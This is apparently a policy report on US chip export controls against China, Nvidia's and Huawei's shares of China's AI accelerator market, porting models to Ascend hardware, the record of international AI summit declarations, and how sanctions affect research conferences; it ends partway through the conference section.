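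Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is in another country, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. But one gap remained, because a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

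### The rule on remote access

BIS filed a rule to close that gap on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, and commercial recommender systems, such as those for products or videos, are exempt. Data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

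"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which is plenty for a university or a small company but far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

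The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most to let chips reach China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Contract chipmakers such as TSMC have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a lesser-known designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

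The rule loosened controls in one respect. It formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, along with a control category for AI model weights. The US government can still restrict a particular model, as it did in June, but its standing controls now focus more clearly on hardware.

The timing of the new rule was due in large part to a scandal. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS then announced that the Treasury and the National Security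 Council had written the rule, although BIS is part of Lutnick's department. The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China has spent heavily on domestic chips since 2014, when it set up its first national semiconductor investment fund. A third fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion. For years Chinese technology companies preferred Nvidia anyway, because its chips were better and their engineers already knew how to use them.

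China's government has become much less willing to let companies choose their chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised licences for the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had any. In September the regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia product made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces also offered cheaper electricity to data centres with Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work.

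Beyond state projects, Beijing has urged companies as well as government agencies to adopt domestic chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Liu (2026) noted in *Nvidia's AI Chip Shipments to China Fall 44%* that companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with American rules.

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that by early November Beijing had not allowed a shipment of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. That is more accelerators than Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. China may still let some of the H200s in, but it has shown that it will accept a shortage to protect its own chipmakers.

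Caixin's *Nvidia Stops Selling H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He returned on 23 November, but George Chen of the Asia Group told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia would "double down on compliance" to avoid looking too close to China.

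### What Nvidia's 34 per cent counts

The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, and Huawei 28 per cent. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the numbers behind those shares:

| Maker | Accelerators shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
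| Nvidia | 678,000, down 44 per cent in a year | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000, up from more than 300,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | not given | 7% |
| Cambricon | not given | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | not given | 4% |
| Hygon | not given | 3% |

IDC counts units, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China* (2026) reports that 1.016 million of the units were not GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia makes, and that Chinese companies dominated this group. These units made up about half of all shipments, but Chinese chips' share of computing power may differ. *Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%* (Xiao, 2026) reports that IDC also did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

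Nvidia's own account is more dramatic. Huang told the Associated Press this year that the company had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, and in October 2025 he said that its share had fallen to zero. Yet IDC found that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, or 55 per cent of the total, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The figures probably measure different things, since Huang seems to have meant current sales of advanced chips, while IDC counted the whole year's shipments, including those from before the H20 ban. Huang also had a reason to make the loss sound total, because he was arguing that the controls had handed Huawei a $50 billion market.

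Independent estimates differ almost as much. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40 per cent in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and expected it to fall to about 8 per cent this year. IDC's figure for the first half is four times Bernstein's forecast.

The 34 per cent is also out of date, and sales both rose and fell in the following months. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter before stopping. That was only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Nvidia therefore depends much less on China than Chinese developers depend on Nvidia.

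A count of chip shipments to China also leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Much of that overseas capacity runs on American chips, so Chinese developers depend on Nvidia more than its market share in China suggests.

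### Delays at Chinese developers

The November rule threatens that rented capacity. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the computing power available to Chinese companies abroad to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

Kok and colleagues report that Tencent expects a future Hunyuan model to take longer to develop because of reduced access to computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for new data centres. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia.

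These are early reactions to a rule that has been in force for just over two weeks, and companies have reasons to prepare investors for bad news. But the companies can't easily find replacements at home. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from those rivals. If Ho is right, the rule could hurt some of the developers whose open-weight models are easiest for foreign evaluators to test.

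### Whether controls work or backfire

Critics of the controls say the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Huawei's shipments rose by as much as 90 per cent in a year, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows also shipped more. ABC News reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. He Hui of the research firm Omdia said China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities".

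Beijing wanted domestic chips long before 2022, so US export controls can't explain its whole policy, but they did change what private companies wanted. A company that wouldn't buy a slower Huawei chip just to support national policy had a much better reason to buy one once Washington could cut off its preferred supplier. Farrell and Newman describe this reaction in states that fear coercion, and it has outlasted the restriction that caused it. When the United States allowed the H200 again, Beijing didn't simply return to buying it.

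IDC's numbers also support the opposite claim, that the controls still limit China's chip supply. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Total shipments were about two million for the half-year, no higher than the 2025 rate of about four million a year. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than doubled. Revenue and units aren't directly comparable, and each newer chip does more work, but China would hardly have chosen flat supply during an AI boom. Demand still exceeds supply, and people still smuggle Nvidia chips into the country.

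Beijing caused some of that shortage by holding back the H200s. Even so, the evidence suggests that China trails in chip quality as well as quantity. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, distinguishes between the number of Chinese chips in use and the chips that developers choose for their most demanding work. Even a Chinese chip that matched the H200 would be behind, because the H200 dates from 2024 and Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

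The two claims are compatible, because the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking but it still can't meet Chinese demand. The difference between them is mainly about the next few years. If SMIC and its suppliers expand quickly, the controls will have given the United States a few years' lead but created a permanent rival. If shortages of memory and chipmaking machines keep holding these companies back, Chinese developers should fall further behind during 2027, when the loss of rented computing power begins to affect their models.

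### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, short for Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. Most AI researchers use neither directly. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each step of the calculation to a kernel, a ready-made routine for the chip. Huawei supplies an adapter for PyTorch, so an engineer with a standard model may need to change only a few lines of code to run it on Huawei's chips.

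Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Ascend chips takes more work when developers have written their own kernels to make the model faster. Engineers have to rewrite these kernels because Ascend chips divide their arithmetic and memory differently. A large model also runs on many chips at once, so engineers must replace the software that lets the chips exchange data. Then they have to check that the model's answers are still as good.

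Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese cloud start-up, documented one such move in June 2025. They adapted DeepSeek's R1 to run on CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system that connects 384 Ascend chips. DeepSeek had built R1 around an eight-bit floating-point format that those chips did not support, so the engineers converted the model to eight-bit whole numbers. They also wrote new kernels for the most demanding parts of the model and reorganised how the chips shared the work. They reported almost no loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks and a text generation speed of 1,943 tokens per second per chip. This was Huawei's account of its own product, but it is detailed enough to show that a skilled team can make such a move.

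That team was only running a finished model. Training is harder, because a run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips, and that it had failed to complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The difficulty has probably eased since then. The Ascend 950 supports eight-bit floating-point numbers, Huawei has been making CANN open source, and AI coding agents can now do much of the rewriting.

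The move adds a source of error to safety evaluations. Two chips that round numbers differently can lead the same model to choose a different word, and over a long task one different word can change what an agent does. Converting the number format may also weaken safeguards in ways that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. Evaluators can handle this by repeating each test many times and comparing averages, as they should anyway. If two laboratories still disagreed, they would need to run the model on each other's hardware to find out why.

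That last step poses a legal problem for American laboratories. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test the chip itself, but this does not clearly cover using one to test a language model.

### Hardware that both sides can inspect

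The hardware split hinders verification more than it hinders testing. Evaluators can judge a model by its answers without trusting the chip it runs on, but inspectors may have to rely on the chips themselves to verify a promise about training, such as a limit on the computation used.

A chip that logs its own activity could sign the log with a secret digital key that the manufacturer puts in the chip. An inspector could then check that nobody had altered the log, but would have to trust that the manufacturer kept the key safe and added no hidden way to forge a signature.

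Export controls make that trust harder to build. Bills in the US Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to stop them from reaching unauthorised places. Technology that proves a chip's location and use would help to verify an agreement, but it would also help Washington enforce controls against China. Beijing has accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in the H20, so it is unlikely to welcome such technology as a safety measure. The two governments also keep chip controls out of their AI dialogue, which makes it awkward for officials there to discuss the subject in detail.

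Inspectors could rely less on the chips by repeating part of the work. The developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, and the inspector would rerun a short stretch between two copies to see whether the results matched. They should match closely if the inspector uses the same type of chip, but on another type small rounding differences accumulate, and a tolerance wide enough to cover them might also hide cheating. The inspector would therefore want the same type of chip as the developer, which export controls may forbid.

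Any limit on total computing also needs a reliable count of chips. Sales records list smuggled Nvidia chips in the wrong place, and outsiders can only estimate how many chips Huawei makes. The November rule could help a little, because foreign data centres must now find out who their customers are. It could also push Chinese developers to move their work to China, where foreign inspectors would find data centres much harder to visit than commercial ones in Malaysia.

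If the whole world had standardised on Nvidia chips, trust would still have been a problem, because China would have had to take an American company's word for everything. With two makes of chip, each side has something the other wants to inspect, which might allow a fairer bargain. Engineers could begin with methods that stay outside the chip, such as measuring a data centre's electricity use or the traffic between its machines. These methods are less precise, but they don't require either side to reveal its chip design or accept the other's.

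Joint testing is much easier to arrange. K3's weights would fit on ten H200s, and two ordinary servers with 16 between them would have enough spare memory to run it. Those servers have about 2 per cent of the computing power at which the remote-access rule applies. An American-headquartered company could probably host them in Singapore, where the exemption means it would not need the new chip licence, and let Chinese researchers use them remotely. It would still have to check the researchers against the Entity List and other restrictions. It should also keep the servers separate from any large data centre with other Chinese customers, because the way the rule adds up computing power may still change. Morrison Foerster regards this as one of the main points still open to comment, and the comment period runs until 19 January.

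## Whether governments still attend and sign the same AI agreements

Governments have met at four general AI summits since 2023, and at three more on military AI. Joint signatures have not consistently become rarer as chips, models and platforms separated, as they should have if the split were carrying over into diplomacy. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse a text on military AI in Spain, and 16 days later both endorsed a general declaration on AI in India.

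### Who came and who signed

The table below covers the general AI summits, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024. UN resolutions have no signatories, so the table shows how the Assembly adopted them.

| Date | Text | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Not given | More than 50 countries | Yes | Yes |
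| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| March 2024 | American UN resolution | Open to all 193 UN members | Consensus | Yes, as sponsor | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | 10 and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Not invited |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 19 listed as main participants | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Attended but did not sign |
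| July 2024 | Chinese UN resolution | Open to all 193 UN members | Consensus | Yes | Yes, as sponsor |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | More than 90 | More than 60 countries | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | More than 100 | 57 to 61 countries, plus organisations | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 85 | 45 countries | No | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 100 | 89 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes |

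Some of these numbers depend on who counted and when. The list attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 countries but includes Estonia twice. The French president's office counted 61, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Countries that signed later may explain the difference.

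The 2026 texts also gained signatories after the meetings. Dawn reported that 35 countries signed in A Coruña on the day. Three weeks later 40 had signed, and an undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. India's declaration went from 88 signatories to 91 in three days when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

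### Safety on the agenda, from Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if someone misused them or their developers lost control of them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies and support an international research network, but they did not promise to test any model.

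On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not in the group. Members planned to develop common test methods and, when safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. They expected governments to work with others that had "aligned interests". So although China signed the declaration, governments kept the summit series' most technical work among allies from the start.

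Leaders from the same ten countries and the EU took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to develop a network "among key partners", which became the network of AI safety institutes. The next day, their ministers met with a larger group and produced the most specific safety text of the series. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: meaningfully helping someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks became severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

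China did not sign the ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit. Chinese officials and Tencent representatives attended the ministers' sessions, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China was invited only to that part of the summit, as it had been at Bletchley. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments at Seoul, and the UK government noted that they included US and Chinese companies. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which the US government added to its Entity List eight months later.

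The hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris dropped "safety" from its name and called it the AI Action Summit. The priorities of those who signed its statement were jobs, energy use, wider access to AI and avoiding market concentration. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They gave safety one short paragraph, in which they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

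The New Delhi declaration, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In its "Secure and Trusted AI" section, the signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognised a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Evaluators might find it useful, but no government has to contribute to it or use it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

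*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the New Delhi summit as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. A poorer country with no frontier developer could reasonably find more of value in the New Delhi text than in the Bletchley one. About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, partly because the hosts invited many more countries and partly because the text contained so little to disagree about.

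### Military AI and the two UN resolutions

The general AI summits leave out military AI. REAIM, a summit series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, covers only military AI and first met nine months before the Bletchley summit. Support for its texts rose from more than 50 countries in 2023 to more than 60 in 2024, then fell. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña summit produced the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both had endorsed the 2023 text, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 one.

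The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, they include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Although none of this was legally binding, some governments were uneasy about the more concrete policies.

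The REAIM summit's text was modest. An expert commission set up under REAIM had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, but RSIS points out that the text included none of these. The summit took place later than planned, and during the delay relations between the United States and Europe worsened over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The drop in support therefore has several possible causes besides the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

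The two General Assembly resolutions were less contentious. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It encouraged governments to find and reduce weaknesses in AI systems before deployment, and called on them not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. China's resolution in July had more than 140 co-sponsors. It focused on helping developing countries acquire skills, infrastructure and technology, and also called for a non-discriminatory business environment. China could cite that phrase against American chip controls, but the United States still supported the resolution.

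Both resolutions excluded military AI and neither was binding. Supporting them did not oblige either government to change its behaviour.

### Decoupling as a cause

The United States and China still signed the same AI agreements as US chip controls tightened in 2022 and 2023, which is evidence against the idea that decoupling makes governments refuse to sign. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, and four months later both countries endorsed the Hague text on military AI. Washington tightened the chip rules again in October 2023, about two weeks before both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

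China's refusals in May and September 2024 fit somewhat better, because they came after two rounds of controls. But China had supported the American resolution in March, and the United States supported China's in July. The general state of the technology relationship cannot by itself explain why China supported some texts and not others within the same six months.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi is the hardest case for the explanation that separate technology stacks keep governments from signing the same AI agreements. The United States and China both signed there, even though their chips and models were much more separate than in 2023. American companies had closed their best models to Chinese customers, and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

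Decoupling could plausibly affect what governments can agree on, even if they keep signing. Rivals who fear giving away secrets might settle for a declaration about skills and energy efficiency. But the general summits began moving away from safety under French and Indian hosts, who had their own reasons to talk about investment and development. The case for decoupling as the cause would be stronger if drafts showed that either power had removed a technical commitment because of export controls.

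### The change of government in Washington

The United States backed all seven texts in the table under President Biden, but has backed only one of three since President Trump took office in January 2025. It gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign in Paris, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. But Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, in a speech that left little doubt that the new administration wanted a different agenda.

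However, a US election cannot explain why China refused two texts in 2024, because Biden was president both times and Xi Jinping led China throughout the period. It also cannot explain why Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, joined the United States in refusing to sign in Paris.

The British government's stated objection was almost the reverse of the American position. A spokesperson said the Paris text lacked practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The government also wanted the text to deal more seriously with national security. This may not have been the whole reason, since Britain was trying to get on with the new American administration. Still, a count of missing signatures does not distinguish a government that wanted more substance from one that wanted less regulation.

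### What the texts asked for

The two meetings of February 2026 offer the best comparison. The same leaders were in office in Washington and Beijing, and the technology had hardly changed in 16 days, so neither decoupling nor the American election can explain on its own why both governments refused the A Coruña text and endorsed the New Delhi one. The meetings differed in subject and in what governments had to promise. The A Coruña principles concerned weapons and chains of command, while in New Delhi governments mostly took note of voluntary projects.

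Another UN vote suggests that the subject of a resolution matters a great deal to how governments vote. In 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. These five countries do not all share a technology supplier or an alliance, but they all have nuclear weapons.

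Comparing Paris with New Delhi helps explain the US position, because both were general summits and the same US administration sent delegates to both. In Paris, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI governance. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, a sensitive subject for the United States, whose companies dominate several markets. The New Delhi text mentions neither the UN bodies nor market concentration, and says that cooperation should respect national sovereignty. The same month, the United States voted against the appointments to the UN panel. It seems to have objected to UN governance of AI and to regulation, rather than to signing anything China had signed.

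China's choices are harder to explain. It signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, which both contain human rights language, so that language doesn't account for its refusal at Seoul. The Seoul ministers planned to share tests through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time and had no part in the leaders' agreement to connect them. Beijing may have seen little reason to endorse a system that other governments had designed without it. If so, leaving China out of the leaders' session contributed to the refusal, and an invitation might have prevented it.

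A declaration's wording is a weak explanation for who signs it, because almost any text contains a phrase that can be blamed after a government rejects it. Wording also depends on politics, since hosts write their declarations for the governments they most want to sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration was widely expected on a Friday and emerged late on Saturday. India may have spent that time removing whatever Washington or Beijing disliked. If so, the American election still mattered because it affected what the declaration left out.

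Ten texts are too few to separate these causes precisely. The texts' subject and wording explain the pattern best. The change of administration explains much of the American part, while decoupling explains little of the overall pattern so far.

### What happened after the signatures

Ministers in Seoul promised work on severe AI risks, to be considered at the Paris summit nine months later. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that 27 nations would work together on thresholds for these risks. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no proposals for them. Governments could have continued the work elsewhere, but they didn't bring it to Paris as planned.

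The companies did better, though not as well as they had promised. The 16 that signed at Seoul agreed to publish policies by the Paris summit explaining when a model's risks would be intolerable and what they would do about it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in March 2025. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two had joined later or published on their own. Zhipu was not on the list. METR's count covers only publication, which is much easier to verify than whether a company follows its policy when a valuable product is ready.

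Two other promises had lasting results. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report, which now appears regularly, and the network of institutes that leaders planned at Seoul was set up within six months. Both promises gave the work to people with staff and a budget. The network's success also supports the case for allies meeting alone, because the plan came from a session to which China was not invited.

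Attendance figures can also mislead, because a minister who stays for two days and a diplomat who reads a prepared statement each count as one delegation. China counts as present at Bletchley and Seoul, but it was missing from the sessions where participants decided who would test models together. The New Delhi summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, an awkward time for senior Chinese officials to travel.

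Governments can also cooperate on part of an agreement they declined to sign. In September 2024, China declined to sign the REAIM text, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on nearly the same principle. China was evidently willing to accept the idea, at least in a bilateral statement that committed the United States and left out the rest of the REAIM text.

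Similarly, at the A Coruña summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held a meeting that highlighted a dialogue on AI and international security between experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution (UNIDIR, 2026). American and Chinese experts could present their joint work at a summit whose final text neither government would endorse. That may matter more than the signatures to someone who wants to keep researchers talking.

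REAIM may not continue. When the Spanish summit closed, RSIS found no indication of whether there would be another or who would host it. RSIS suggests that any future meeting should spend less time on new texts and more on putting the existing ones into practice. Meanwhile, the Netherlands and South Korea have taken military AI to the UN General Assembly, with resolutions in 2024 and 2025 and a three-day informal exchange planned for Geneva in June 2026.

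### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next general summit at Geneva's Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's priorities are using AI for prosperity and encouraging its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is therefore more prominent than in the New Delhi text, though still much less so than at Bletchley.

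The government chose Fabiola Gianotti to shape the programme and recruit participants. She led CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to keep scientists from rival countries working on the same machine. Her budget is modest, with an expected cost of nearly six million Swiss francs according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

Swiss officials have described several aims for the Geneva AI summit, and technical safety is not prominent among them. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI. He also wants the summit to contribute to international cooperation, since no country can settle the open questions about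 regulation alone. In July he stressed the participation of developing countries and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The August announcement names no countries that have agreed to attend, so American and Chinese participation is still uncertain. Both countries have taken part in all four general summits and have diplomats permanently based in Geneva, so each will probably send someone. It is much less certain whom they will send. The United States could again send working-level officials, as it did to the Global Dialogue there in July.

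Switzerland is relying partly on its neutrality. In ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), Katharina Frey, an adviser at the foreign ministry, said the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected that value. But officials also want to highlight international law and fundamental rights, and the government has linked the summit to a "rules-based international order". Judging by what each country has signed, the United States could find that emphasis harder to accept than China would, especially if the text gives the UN a larger role. A separate statement on how to test models might attract more governments, because they could support it without accepting everything else.

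Switzerland, as host, has its own stake in the split between American and Chinese AI. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced an official preparatory event near Lausanne, planned for 10 November, on the country's dependence on both. The organisers described the export controls on American frontier models as a shock that had made this dependence concrete. The Geneva meeting may therefore attract many governments that worry about both suppliers and want to hear from engineers on both sides.

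The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Switzerland's, in 2028, Swissinfo reported. The UAE has since signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, so China's response to an Emirati invitation will be better evidence of whether the summits can stay shared than its response to one from neutral Switzerland.

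## Whether research conferences and standards bodies can stay open under sanctions

A government decides for itself whether to send a minister to Geneva, but a researcher in Beijing who wants to present a paper abroad depends on others, including the conference organiser's lawyers. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, meets this month in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, but a Californian non-profit runs it, so US sanctions law applies to it in all three cities. In March the non-profit announced much stricter limits than the law requires. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott and don't appear to have withdrawn the call.

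### What the law forbids

The SDN list includes terrorists and hackers, but it can also affect scientific conferences. Unlike the Entity List, it prohibits providing services to a listed party, and reviewing a paper is arguably a service. In 1988 Congress added an exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and articles, to the law behind most US sanctions. The Treasury reads it as covering only works that already exist. An American could reprint a finished Iranian article, but in 2003 the Treasury decided that IEEE, a professional body for engineers, needed a licence to edit one before publication.

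The Treasury reversed that decision in 2004. This let IEEE's journals continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) notes that substantially rewriting a paper, or writing one jointly with a sanctioned party, could still count as a forbidden service. After American publishers sued, the Treasury also allowed those activities for most authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

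Those decisions dealt with embargoed countries and left open what a publisher may do for an organisation on the SDN list. The list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Tang (2026) in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written for AI practitioners, reports that no court has ruled on whether peer review is a forbidden service and cites a 2024 settlement as the closest precedent. In that settlement, the Treasury accepted that sanctioned people could speak at a public conference, but only under narrow conditions, including that no money changed hands.

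Export rules restrict science less than sanctions do. The Commerce Department does not control information researchers have published, or manuscripts they send to co-authors, reviewers or the organisers of open conferences with the intent to publish. The exclusion depends on openness, so it doesn't automatically cover unpublished findings presented at an invitation-only safety meeting. The law gives the least protection to some of the most useful safety discussions, because evaluators have good reasons not to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities.

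### Three authors

Huawei is on the Entity List and on a separate Treasury list of Chinese companies with alleged military or surveillance links. The Treasury list only restricts trading in the companies' securities. Neither listing stops NeurIPS from reviewing and publishing a Huawei engineer's paper on, for example, protecting AI agents from hostile instructions. A reviewer could break the export rules by including controlled, unpublished technical knowledge in the comments, but comments on a nine-page paper rarely contain any. The engineer can also attend the conference and discuss published work with anyone. An American chip designer who offered there to help with Huawei's unreleased hardware would need legal advice.

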